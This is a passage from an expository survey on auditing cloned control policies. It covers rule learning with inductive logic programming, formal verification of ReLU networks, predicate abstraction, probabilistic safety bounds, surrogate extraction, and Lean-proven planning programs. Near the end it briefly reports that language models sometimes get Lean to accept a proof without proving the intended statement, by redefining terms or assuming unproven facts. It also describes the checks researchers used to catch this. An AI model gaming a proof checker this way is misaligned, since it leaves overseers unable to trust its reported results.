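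The difference in collisions is too large to be chance, but the two policies had different information. The clone received the positions of surrounding vehicles and its own speed. The rules also used the other vehicles' relative speeds and whether there was a lane on each side, both of which matter for a safe lane change. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using rules. If the 100 runs were independent, the absence of collisions is also consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3% per run.

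Popper couldn't learn formulas with numbers in them, so Sharifi and Fallah wrote the equations for acceleration by hand and used Popper only to learn when each one applies. They also warn that most ILP systems handle mislabelled examples badly. One wrong label may leave no rule that fits all the examples, or force a more complicated one. This problem would be much worse with labels from real drivers, who make mistakes and disagree.

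### Rules for building towers

Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, used Popper to learn from examples of correct and incorrect constructions what a robot should build. The simulated robot stacks blocks into towers on a 3×3 grid. Stone belongs at the bottom, followed by brick, glass and wood. One tower stands in the centre and the others stand on permitted neighbouring squares.

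The positive examples come from a planner that follows the correct rules, which the researchers wrote beforehand. They made negative examples by swapping blocks to create forbidden arrangements, such as stone on glass, placing towers on forbidden squares, and adding blocks that belong in no tower. Each kind of mistake excludes a particular over-general rule. If the learner never saw a tower in the wrong place, the rule "a tower may stand anywhere" would fit all the examples.

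Popper first learned which material belongs at which level, then what counts as a tower, and finally where towers may stand, with each concept available as background knowledge for the next. The definition of a tower is recursive. A list of blocks is a tower from level Z upwards if its first block belongs at level Z and the remaining blocks form a tower from the next level upwards. A separate rule covers the last block. Because the definition specifies no height, it applies to towers of any height for which the materials are known.

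To test this property, the researchers trained the system on towers two or three blocks high, then gave it tasks that also required a four-block tower. For the test tasks, they also blocked the squares used in training, opened others, and used different blocks. They told the system that wood belongs at level four, so it only had to work out that a taller tower follows the same pattern. Across 40 pairs of training and test tasks, the system needed an average of 243 examples to learn all three concepts exactly and complete every task. When the researchers chose the examples by hand so that each excluded more wrong rules, 77 were enough.

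With fewer examples, the robot sometimes completed the task even though its rules didn't match the correct ones. Borys and Stepanova could detect this because they had the correct rules to compare with. For a real task, a developer would see only that the robot had succeeded. The experiments also used no camera images, no physical robot and no accidental labelling errors.

### How much depends on predicates chosen by hand

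Borys and Stepanova chose the three concepts, the order in which to learn them, and the predicates allowed in each definition. They included some irrelevant predicates, such as colour, shape and diagonal neighbours, so Popper still had to find the right ones. But they warn that a larger vocabulary can make the search take too long or fail. Sharifi and Fallah also removed predicates that they thought were irrelevant to a rule. Removing predicates speeds up the search, but it makes the result depend on the developer's judgment of what matters. If the developer leaves out a relevant fact, such as the speed of the vehicle in front, the learner may be unable to express the condition that would make the rule safe.

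Bonet and Geffner's program depends less on such choices because it generates its own features, over 13,000 of them for Spanner, but it builds them from the predicates in the domain description. If that description didn't record where the spanners lie, no feature could distinguish walking past a spanner from an ordinary walk, and WRAPPER's negative example would make GENEX report failure. The developer could then infer that the vocabulary is too limited, but only after a trial run had produced the negative example, because the over-general policy would fit every earlier step.

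On a physical robot, a program also has to work out from sensor data whether each predicate holds. Planning problems supply these facts directly, highD provides measured positions, and Borys and Stepanova assume that the facts are given. If a camera system fails to detect a spanner in the shadows and reports the floor as clear, a worker with a correct rule will still walk past the spanner.

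## What can formal verification prove about a neural policy?

*Formal verification* uses mathematical reasoning to check a whole set of states at once, whereas a test covers only one state or one run. The auditor gives a verifier program the network's weights, a set of inputs and a *specification*, a precise statement of what the policy must or must not do. The verifier then proves that no input in the set violates the specification, returns a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory without an answer. Verification does not depend on how the network was trained, so methods tried on policies trained by reinforcement learning also apply to clones.

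### Checking a single decision

The simplest specifications concern one decision. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) gives the example of a boat that must never choose to move left in a certain region of states near a coastline. A verifier can check such a property by searching for a violation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes how the verifier writes the network and the negation of the property as one set of logical constraints. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input in the specified region.

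A network for the Spanner corridor can be small enough to check by hand. Suppose the clone computes

$$f(c, s) = \max(0,\, c - 1) + 0.5 - s$$

and walks on whenever f is positive. The input c is the number of spanners the worker carries, and s is 1 if a spanner lies at his location and 0 if not. On a clear floor, f is at least 0.5, so he always walks on. If a spanner lies there, f is −0.5 when he carries none or one, and 0.5 when he carries two. The network therefore conforms to the "two is enough" rule. The specification is that the worker never walks on when s = 1.

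The term max(0, c − 1) is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear in each case, so an exact verifier can treat the two separately. With s = 1 and c ≤ 1, the unit outputs 0 and f is −0.5, so there is no violation. With s = 1 and c ≥ 1, f is c − 1.5, which is positive for any c above 1.5.

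The number of cases doubles with every unit, so a network with 128 ReLUs has 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. *SMT solvers*, which search for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions, avoid trying them all by discarding many combinations whenever they find a contradiction. *Mixed-integer programming* is another exact method, which *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses. It gives each unit a switch δ. If x is the unit's input and z its output, the constraints are

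$$0 \le z - x \le M\delta, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

where M is a number larger than any value the unit can take. Setting δ to 0 forces z = x, and setting it to 1 forces z = 0. An optimiser then looks for the largest possible f under these constraints. If that maximum is zero or less, the worker never walks on. Neither method is fast on every network, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

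Bounding methods take less computation because they only work out a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. For c from 0 to 1, c − 1 lies between −1 and 0, so the unit outputs 0 and f is −0.5. This proves the property without splitting into cases. For c from 0 to 2, c − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the unit's output between 0 and 1, and f between −0.5 and 0.5. This range neither proves nor disproves the property, because a calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, max(0, c) − c is zero for every c from 0 to 2, but subtracting one range from the other gives −2 to 2, since the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same c.

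If the range is inconclusive, the verifier can split the inputs and calculate again, a method called *branch and bound*. The worker carries a whole number of spanners, so the inputs split into c = 0 or 1, where the property already holds, and c = 2, where f is 0.5. The verifier returns c = 2, s = 1 as a counterexample.

Splitting can also measure the share of an input region where a policy violates a property. Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool called ProVe that does this. The share is not a failure rate. In the example with s = 1, it is 25% if c can be any number from 0 to 2, and one third if c must be a whole number in that range.

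### From one decision to a whole run

The verifier's counterexample is a real fault in the network, but a run can reach it only if the corridor has at least three spanners.

A verifier can take this into account. If there are N spanners in total, c + s can't exceed N, so a worker standing beside a spanner carries at most N − 1. For N = 2, the verifier has to check only c = 0 and c = 1, and the interval calculation above proves that the worker never leaves a spanner behind. For N = 3, it also has to check c = 2, where the property fails.

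This argument is an example of deductive verification, one of three families of methods that *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes. The others are reachability analysis, which moves the whole set of starting states forward step by step, and abstraction, which replaces the system with a smaller one. All three need a model of the environment that specifies where a run can start and what each action does.

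With such a model, a program could list every state the policy can reach. Alternatively, it could write out the first few steps as one set of constraints and have a solver search for a violation, a method called *bounded model checking*. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) tested both methods on small planning problems. Listing the states took less than a second on a simplified racetrack but exceeded the 4 GB memory limit on every other problem. On those problems, bounded model checking got through at most seven steps in 12 hours, and at most four with the largest networks, because the constraints contain a copy of the network for every step. It can still help find short counterexamples. For example, in a corridor with spanners at three successive locations, the clone's fatal step is its sixth.

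### Grouping states with predicates

Vinzent and colleagues developed *policy predicate abstraction*, a method that needs only one copy of the network at a time. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "the worker carries at least two spanners". States in which all the chosen predicates have the same values form a group. The method draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy would step from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. Every real run follows a path of arrows, although some paths correspond to no real run. If no path leads from a group containing a starting state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

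Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the clone leaves no spanner behind in a two-spanner corridor, using the predicates c ≥ 2 and s = 1. The worker eventually enters the group "at least two carried, none here". In a real run, no spanners are left ahead of him at that point, but the group also contains a state with another one ahead, since neither predicate excludes it. From that state, a path of arrows leads to a third spanner and past it. This violation is *spurious*, meaning no real run corresponds to it.

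Adding the predicate c + s + a ≤ 2, where a is the number of spanners still ahead, can remove the spurious violation. The predicate is true at the start, and it stays true when the worker walks on from an empty location or picks up a spanner, because neither action changes the sum. A state with two spanners in the worker's hands and another on the floor can no longer appear on the path, because its sum would be at least three, so the proof succeeds. In a corridor with three spanners, the sum is three from the start and the violation is real.

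To decide whether to draw an arrow, the program must check whether the policy takes a given action anywhere in a group. Vinzent and colleagues found a general SMT solver too slow for this and used Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. Marabou treats whole numbers as continuous, so for the corridor network it might return a solution in which the worker has 1.7 spanners. The program would then run Marabou again with c ≤ 1 and with c ≥ 2, and continue until it found a whole-number solution or ruled one out.

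The tested policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. With suitable predicates, the program proved the block-stacking policies safe from every permitted starting state, meaning that the number of blocks on the table never exceeds a limit. For the 8-puzzle, in which tiles slide around a 3×3 grid, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. On the racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which defeats the purpose of grouping them. For some sets of predicates, verification was faster with the policy than without it, because following one policy leads to fewer states than allowing any action.

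In these experiments, people supplied the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), using *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, an established technique from software verification. The program starts with no predicates. When it finds a path to an unsafe state, it tries to follow the path with real states. If the policy chooses a different action at some state along the path, the program adds predicates that separate that state from one where the policy chooses the required action, then searches again. Vinzent and colleagues prove that, given enough time, this always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample.

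The table shows how long verification took for some of the policies, by the number of units in each hidden layer. In the last problem, a truck must not cross a bridge while carrying too heavy a load.

| Problem | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 minutes | safe, 5 minutes | safe, 1.6 hours |
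| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 hours | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11.1 hours | safe, 11.7 hours |
| Truck and bridge | unsafe, 1 second | unsafe, 64 seconds | unsafe, 1 second |

Of the 27 policies, the program proved 14 safe and found counterexamples for six. It ran out of time on the other seven. The general-purpose verifier nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but it found counterexamples for the same six, sometimes much faster. All these counterexamples were at most four steps long, so finding them was easier than proving safety.

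### Bounding the probability of failure

A proof of this kind covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. On a slippery racetrack where any action may fail, every action could fail in a row, so any policy can crash. Vinzent and colleagues therefore removed the slipperiness from that problem. Where chance matters, proving an upper limit on the probability of failure is more useful.

The same applies to a clone that samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.1% at every step, the chance that it takes that action at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

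*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates such a limit for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their training resembles imitation learning because the networks learned to reproduce a large table of optimised values in about a thousandth of the storage. Each network has four inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are horizontally close. It has five hidden layers of 25 units and chooses among nine pieces of advice.

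The program divides the possible inputs into boxes called cells and uses a verifier to find out which advice the network could give somewhere in each cell. Where more than one piece of advice is possible, it divides the cell further. Then it assumes the worst about whatever remains uncertain. The limit P(k) on the probability of a near-collision from cell k is

$$P(k) = \max_{a \in A_k} \sum_i p_i \max_{k' \in C_i} P(k')$$

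where A_k is the set of advice the network might give in the cell, p_i is the probability of outcome i, and C_i is the set of cells where that outcome could put the aircraft. Cells that contain a near-collision have a limit of 1. Suppose only one piece of advice is possible, with a 70% outcome that leads to cells with limits of 0.1 or 0.3, and a 30% outcome that leads to a cell with a limit of 0.5. The limit is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36. If half of the original cell can lead only to the cell with 0.1, splitting it lowers the limit for that half to 0.22.

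Smaller cells gave much lower limits. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 100%, which is no guarantee. With 8.9 million cells, the limit for encounters that begin 40 seconds ahead fell to 3.05%, and with 12 million to 2.68%, at about four times the computing time. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved a limit of 6.05% after about ten days on nine processor cores. This figure covers the worst starting cell, with both aircraft descending fast, and holds only for their model of pilot response, in which an aircraft moves against the advice 20% of the time. Early in the project, the method also exposed an error in how the policy had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say would have been easy to overlook.

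Bacci and Parker used a similar approach in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for controllers whose commands sometimes fail, for example by executing twice. Their 2022 paper covers policies that choose actions at random. For each group of states, the program calculates the lowest and highest probability the network could give to each action, then uses the worst-case probabilities within those ranges.

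The tested networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In one task, the policy has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. When the program grouped states into rectangles, it proved only that the probability of the ball stopping was at most 63%. With octagons, which fit the policy's behaviour more closely, the upper bound for the same policy was zero. A high bound may therefore reflect a crude calculation and isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous. For a car that follows another, the upper bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the settings. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the upper bound on the probability of failure within six steps was 5.7%. These step counts were typically the highest the program could check within three hours.

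### What is within reach in 2026

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends predicate abstraction to probabilities. Its program decides whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a given value, and repeated calls give increasingly tight upper and lower bounds on that probability. The paper reports informative bounds on problems where the best general-purpose probabilistic verifiers were ineffective. The comparison shows progress, but also that established tools still can't simply be applied to neural policies.

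The networks in the experiments above are tiny by current standards. Each aircraft network has about 3,000 weights, including the constants added at each unit. Verifiers can handle larger networks when checking only one decision, but the number of inputs also limits them. Halving the range of each of four inputs produces 16 cells, while halving the ranges of 100 inputs produces about 10³⁰. Katz and colleagues say that their method won't scale well to images. The transformer policy mentioned earlier represents each image with 153,600 numbers, which is far too many for the method to handle, even with faster computers.

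Some researchers compromise by extracting a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, and verifying that instead. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, take another approach and combine verification with a targeted search for failures. They point out that verification is only as reliable as the abstraction and the recorded runs behind the model. For the corridor clone, a model built from two-spanner recordings would contain no third spanner, so the verifier could not find failures that involve one.

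### What a proof leaves open

The same problem arises if somebody writes the model by hand. In a model with two spanners, the proof that the clone never leaves one behind is correct even though the over-general rule is still in the network. The auditor has to decide to include a third spanner, just as a tester would. The model also has to describe correctly what each action does, which is easy in a planning problem but hard for a gripper that handles soft or slippery objects.

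Most of the whole-run proofs above each cover a single problem size. The policy for four blocks is a different network from the policy for six, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other. Graph neural networks can accept any number of objects, but in 2023 Vinzent and colleagues described verification support for them as a major step still to come.

A proof about single decisions can sometimes cover problems of every size. Suppose a retrained clone computes 0.5 − s instead of f. When a spanner lies at the worker's location, the result is −0.5 no matter what he carries, so he never walks past one. As with the expert's rules, leaving no spanner behind guarantees success. The proof covers every corridor because the network always has the same two inputs and because somebody knew which property of a single decision would guarantee success.

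Cameras make the inputs hard to specify. An auditor can write "s = 1" for the corridor network, but nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixel values show a spanner on the floor. An auditor can take one photograph and prove that the policy's action stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof covers sensor noise, but not a spanner that has moved half a metre, because the move changes many pixels by a large amount. The robot policies that reached for an object's old position failed after large changes like this.

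The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. "Never walk past a spanner" is too strict when there are more spanners than nuts. A safety specification can be too weak as well, since a worker who never leaves the shed satisfies this rule. In Vinzent and colleagues' experiments, a run ends if the policy picks an impossible action, and it counts as safe if nothing bad has happened by then. Their method could in principle check for policies that get stuck, but the queries would be much harder to solve.

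A better specification for the corridor is that the worker never enters a dead end. If n is the number of loose nuts, he is in a dead end whenever

$$c + s + a < n$$

because the usable spanners in his hands, at his location and ahead of him are then too few. This condition allows him to leave spare spanners behind. It also doesn't mention the number two, so an auditor could write it without suspecting the clone's rule. In a model with three spanners and three nuts, a verifier would find the run in which the worker walks past the last spanner and c + s + a falls from three to two.

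## How can relational rules help to check a neural policy?

Rule learners and verifiers both look for a case in which a policy takes an action that it shouldn't. Walking on is wrong, for example, in the state s where the worker holds two spanners and a third lies at his feet. For a rule learner, the statement walk(s) is a negative example, and any hypothesis that implies it is faulty. For a verifier, s is a counterexample, and the network is faulty if it walks on there.

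A specification does the work of many negative examples at once. "Never walk on when a spanner lies here" excludes walk(s) for every state with a spanner on the floor, whatever the worker carries. A rule learner can take the specification as background knowledge, written as a clause that defines an error:

`error(S) :- walk(S), spanner_here(S).`

The learner then has to find rules that do not imply an error. With this clause, it would reject the rule "two is enough" without a three-spanner demonstration, but only if the background knowledge describes a state with two spanners in hand and one on the floor. A verifier depends on its model of the environment in the same way.

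A rule learner revises its rules until they fit all the examples, without any guarantee about other cases. A verifier checks a network over a whole set of states without changing it, but it returns a single bad state rather than a corrected rule. Developers then have to retrain the network and verify it again, and one counterexample may not be enough to remove the fault. If the rule language includes "at least three", a learner could respond to the new example with "walk on if you carry at least three". That rule fails in a corridor with four spanners, and a retrained network could make the same mistake.

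Stein and colleagues trace the idea of alternating between synthesis and verification to 2006 work on program synthesis. In that work, a verifier checks a candidate program, the synthesiser uses the counterexample to propose a better one, and the cycle continues until the verifier accepts a candidate.

A rule learner can also summarise what a verifier finds. Take the corridor network from the previous section, f(c, s) = max(0, c − 1) + 0.5 − s, which walks on when f is positive. If an auditor checks it for zero to four carried spanners, the verifier can return three violations, at c = 2, 3 and 4 with s = 1. Given these as positive examples of a violation and the remaining states as negative ones, a learner could produce

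`violates(S) :- spanner_here(S), carries(S,K), K ≥ 2.`

This rule also predicts violations at five spanners and above, which the verifier can confirm.

### Checking a readable copy of the network

A *surrogate* is a readable model, such as a rule set or a decision tree, that a program fits to a network's behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a well-known method for building one, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree by imitation, with the network as the expert. The program runs the tree, records what the network would do in the states the tree reaches, adds these records to the training examples and fits a new tree. According to Liu's *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), value estimates also guide the imitation, and the method has led to formal verification results on several control tasks. The estimates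 show how much reward depends on the choice in each state, so the program can prioritise the states where a mistake would lose the most reward. Behavioural cloning doesn't produce such estimates, so an auditor of a cloned policy would have to obtain them separately.

A tree for the corridor network could first test whether a spanner lies where the worker is standing. If there is none, he walks on. If there is one, the tree tests whether he already carries at least two. If he does, he walks on; otherwise, he stays and picks it up. A program can check a specification by going through the tree's branches one at a time. In this tree, it would find a branch where the worker walks on although a spanner is on the floor. A tree with 1,000 branches has 1,000 cases to check, far fewer than most ReLU networks have.

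The resulting proof is about the tree, so it covers the released policy if the developers release the tree instead of the network. If they release the network, the proof applies only where the network and the tree choose the same action.

### How a perfect copy can hide the fault

*Fidelity* is the share of states in which a surrogate and its network choose the same action. Suppose an auditor records how the corridor network acts in corridors with two spanners and fits the rule "walk on if no spanner lies here".

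| Spanners carried (c) | Spanner here (s) | In two-spanner runs | f(c, s) | Network walks on | Surrogate walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | −0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | −0.5 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0.5 | **yes** | **no** |

The surrogate has 100% fidelity to the network on the recorded states. It is also the expert's rule, so it passes every check. An auditor could prove that the surrogate never leaves a spanner behind, however long the corridor is, and still release a network that leaves spanners behind.

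Adding a few larger corridors to the recordings reveals the disagreement but barely lowers the fidelity score. With spanners at successive locations, the worker makes five decisions on the way to the gate in a two-spanner corridor and six in a three-spanner one. Over 99 two-spanner runs and one three-spanner run, the surrogate matches the network on 500 of 501 decisions, a fidelity of 99.8%. The single mismatch is the fatal step, so an auditor should examine each mismatch, however few there are.

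Small disagreement rates also add up over a run. If a surrogate matches its network on 99% of steps and the mismatches are independent, the two agree on every step in only 37% of 100-step runs.

The states for fitting should come from the whole family of instances the policy has to handle, including sizes missing from the demonstrations. Querying the network takes far less effort than questioning a human expert, so there is little reason to use only the demonstrated states. In the corridor, testing it with zero to ten carried spanners, with and without one on the floor, takes 22 queries and reveals the rule. The fitting set should also include rare states that the specification mentions and states from the network's own runs, since those are the ones it will face.

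A verifier can then search for states the auditor overlooked, where the network and the surrogate disagree. For the rule in the table, it returns c = 2, s = 1. The auditor adds this state as a *positive* example of walking on, because the aim is to describe what the network does. (If the aim were to repair the policy, the same state would be a negative example.) The new surrogate is "walk on if no spanner lies here or if you carry at least two", and the verifier finds no further disagreement for whole numbers of spanners. The rule now describes the network exactly in these states, so any proof about the rule also holds for the network.

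This takes as much verification as checking a specification directly, and it works only for networks that a verifier can handle. But the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to forbid, because someone who reads the clause "or if you carry at least two" can see that it is wrong without having suspected it beforehand.

### Extracted rules in practice

Two studies from 2026 extracted rules from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and both show that such rules can be far from an exact description of the policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded the behaviour of trained agents and translated each state into facts, using predicates they had chosen. They gave the results to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that looks for the shortest rules that fit. For each example, the rules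 must imply the action the agent took and must not imply any of its other actions. This labelling is risky with an expert's demonstrations but safer here, because the rules only have to describe what the agent does.

In one task, two robots carry requested shelves through a simulated warehouse. One of the learned rules is

`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

where semicolons separate conditions that must all hold. The robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one cell to the north. The rule is easy to read, but the whole rule set accounts for only a minority of what the robots do. Veronese and colleagues measure this with an *activation rate*. For an action a, it is

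$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent takes } a \text{ and the rules call for } a}{\text{steps where the agent takes } a}$$

The rate for the full rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. This rate differs from fidelity because it doesn't penalise rules that call for an action when the agent does something else. In the corridor, the rules "always walk on" and "always pick up" would score 100% for both actions without showing when the agent takes each one.

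The breakdown by action is more useful. The rate for loading a shelf grew during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to describe because a robot can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. When they applied the rules from the small warehouse to recordings from larger and harder ones, most rates fell, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. The corridor surrogate should have been tested this way, and relational rules make such a test easy because they apply to a larger warehouse without changes. The extracted rules also kept changing after the agents' average reward had levelled off, so an auditor should extract rules from the version due for release, even if an earlier one scored the same.

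In a single-author preprint from a company, Liu used simpler rules without variables. He trained eight networks from different random starting points on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum must swing up. A program divided the range of each state variable into four intervals, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells for CartPole. A cell became a rule if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of its visits.

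On CartPole, the rules covered an average of 47.7% of the steps in new runs and matched their network's action on an average of 88.7% of the covered steps, which implies that they predicted the action correctly on roughly 42% of all steps. In a trial with two networks and a stricter admission threshold of 90%, the rules covered only 0.41% and 6.98% of steps. Fidelity should therefore be reported with coverage, because a surrogate can look accurate by leaving out the difficult states.

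Comparing the rules of two networks was even less informative. The rule sets of one pair shared 77 cells and gave the same action in all of them. But on 10,000 new states, half from each network's own runs, the networks agreed only 51.4% of the time, where random guessing between two actions would give about 50%. In test runs, one network kept the pole up for the full 500 steps and the other averaged 131. Liu observed that each network almost always chose a single action in the states the other visited. He also suspects that the cells are too coarse, so two networks can share a rule for a cell while differing on many states inside it.

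How the examples are labelled also matters. Liu took his original rules from actions recorded during training, when the networks chose partly at random. In use, the networks always take their highest-rated action. On Acrobot, he combined the rules of all eight networks into one policy, which scored −443 on average (the worst possible score is −500). After he relabelled the same recordings with each network's highest-rated action, the combined rules scored −142. But the eight networks scored −500 in every test, so rules that do this well can't be faithful copies of any of them. On CartPole, relabelling slightly lowered the score, from 206 to 191.

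Liu also used the rules during training, forcing each network to follow the rules extracted from its own earlier behaviour. On CartPole, all four networks that had reached the maximum score of 500 did worse with the rules, while three of the other four improved. The method updated the rules every 50 episodes, but it counted the forced actions as evidence for the rules. On average, forced actions made up 68% of the observations behind the final rule set, and the program never withdrew a rule. Extracted rules describe a policy's habits, good and bad, so they can't replace a specification of what the policy should do.

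### Networks with relations built in

Auditing is easier if the network itself works with objects and relations. A *graph neural network* does this by giving each object a list of numbers. In each round, every object receives messages from related objects, sums them or combines them in a similar way, and updates its own numbers. The network uses the same weights for every object, so it can handle a corridor with two spanners or 20. Ståhlberg and colleagues used such networks for the Spanner experiments described at the beginning.

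The network receives only relations, not names, so renaming the objects can't change its decision. If four interchangeable spanners lie at four locations, there are 24 ways to assign them, and an auditor has to test only one of these.

The design also limits the network to what two-variable logic with counting can express, as mentioned earlier. Bonet and Geffner cite Barceló and colleagues (2020) and Grohe (2021) for this result. A formula in this logic may use only two variable names, though it can reuse them, and it can count with expressions such as "there are at least two y". The following formula says that the worker is at location x and a spanner lies there:

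$$\exists y\,(\text{worker}(y) \wedge \text{at}(y,x)) \;\wedge\; \exists y\,(\text{spanner}(y) \wedge \text{at}(y,x))$$

The second y is unrelated to the first, so two variable names are enough. The limit exists because a message encodes what kind of neighbour an object has, but not which one, so the network can't check whether two chains of relations lead to the same object.

For example, a small delivery problem has two packages in two vehicles, which are in different cities. In state A, each package is already in its destination city. In state B, the destinations are swapped.

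| | Package 1 is in | Package 1 must go to | Package 2 is in | Package 2 must go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | vehicle 1, city 1 | city 1 | vehicle 2, city 2 | city 2 |
| State B | vehicle 1, city 1 | city 2 | vehicle 2, city 2 | city 1 |

In both states, every package is in one vehicle and has one destination. Every vehicle carries one package and is in one city, and every city contains one vehicle and is the destination of one package. All packages therefore start with the same numbers and receive the same messages in every round. The same is true among vehicles and among cities. So the network produces the same output for both states, although the right action is to unload in state A and to drive in state B. Telling the states apart requires a statement about three objects, namely that the package is in a vehicle and the vehicle is in the package's destination city.

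This is a simplified version of the parcel-delivery failure described earlier. Because of the limit, an auditor can predict some faults before training. If the correct rule needs three variables, the network will learn something else, however many demonstrations it receives, and what it learns may still fit them all. The auditor can check for this by writing out the correct rule, or by looking for two states that the network can't distinguish but need different actions.

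The limit still allows the corridor fault. Expressing "the worker carries at least two spanners" takes one variable and a count, so a graph network can learn the rule "two is enough" just as any other network can.

The choice of expert can cause a related problem. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that some families of problems have general policies but no *optimal* general policy. In Blocksworld, for example, a gripper rearranges piles of blocks. Simple policies solve every instance, but finding the shortest plan is computationally intractable, so no policy that decides quickly can always follow one. A clone trained only on shortest plans therefore can't reproduce the expert's choices at every size. It might fit the small instances with rules that don't extend to larger ones.

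### A program with a proof for every size

Developers can also replace the network with a program and prove that the program works for every instance. Stein and colleagues did this for standard planning problems using Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. A large language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the programs and the proofs. Lean's kernel, a small trusted part of the system, checked every step, so nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning.

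A converter first translates the planning problem's predicates and actions into Lean by fixed rules. The language model then writes a function called solve, which takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a complete plan. Finally, it has to prove that

$$\forall s, g:\ \text{valid}(s,g) \Rightarrow \text{solve}(s,g) \text{ can be carried out from } s \text{ and reaches } g$$

The Spanner program collects every usable spanner on the way to the gate and then tightens the nuts. A proof must show that the worker reaches the gate with all the usable spanners, that there are at least as many of these as nuts, and that each tightening uses up one spanner and one loose nut, so he never runs out. A program that stopped collecting at two spanners couldn't be proved correct, because it would fail with three nuts.

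All 13 programs, one for each problem family, worked on six small test instances each, and ten of the programs did so at the first attempt. The language model then proved 12 of the 13 programs correct. For seven, it wrote the whole proof at once and corrected it when Lean reported errors. For the others, it responded that the proof was too complex, so the researchers had it sketch the proof first, then fill in and repair the parts separately. The table shows what some of the families required.

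| Family | Exchanges with the language model for the proof | Definitions and lemmas it wrote for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 3 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| Ferry | 3 | 7 | 12 minutes |
| Blocksworld | 24 | 42 | 30 minutes |
| Spanner | 36 | 46 | 49 minutes |
| Rovers | 45 | 66 | 54 minutes |
| Transport | no proof found | – | – |

The times cover writing both the program and the proof, and Stein and colleagues don't report the monetary cost. The failed proof attempt on Transport leaves open whether its program is correct for all sizes, because a failed attempt yields no counterexample. The program did solve every problem in the easy and medium test sets of a 2023 planning competition.

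The success rate also reflects some preparation. The researchers gave the language model strategies from their earlier work, checked and revised where necessary, so it didn't have to invent them. For every family except Rovers, they had already proved by hand that the earlier programs based on such strategies were correct. They also left out four families from the earlier work, one because language models struggle to find a general plan for it and two because it is hard to specify which instances are solvable.

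Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof without proving the intended statement, for example by redefining its terms or assuming something unproven. Stein and colleagues therefore checked that the final file contained the exact theorem, relied only on Lean's standard axioms and didn't change how Lean reads later code. They also rebuilt each file from scratch and checked it again.

The proof still depends on the definition of "valid", which a person has to write. For Spanner, the conditions include that there are at least as many spanners as nuts, the links between locations contain no loop, and all nuts start loose. If the conditions allow an unsolvable instance, the theorem is false, so no proof exists. If they are too narrow, for example "exactly two nuts and two spanners", a program that stops after collecting two spanners can pass.

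These programs aren't learned from demonstrations, and the method needs a complete formal description of the task, so it can't replace a policy that works from camera images. Where such a description exists, an auditor could use the proven program instead of a planner to show that a clone's failure on a valid instance was avoidable. But the theorem covers only plans from valid starting states. To use the program from the middle of a run, when the worker is already holding spanners, the auditor might have to widen the conditions to include such states and obtain a new proof.
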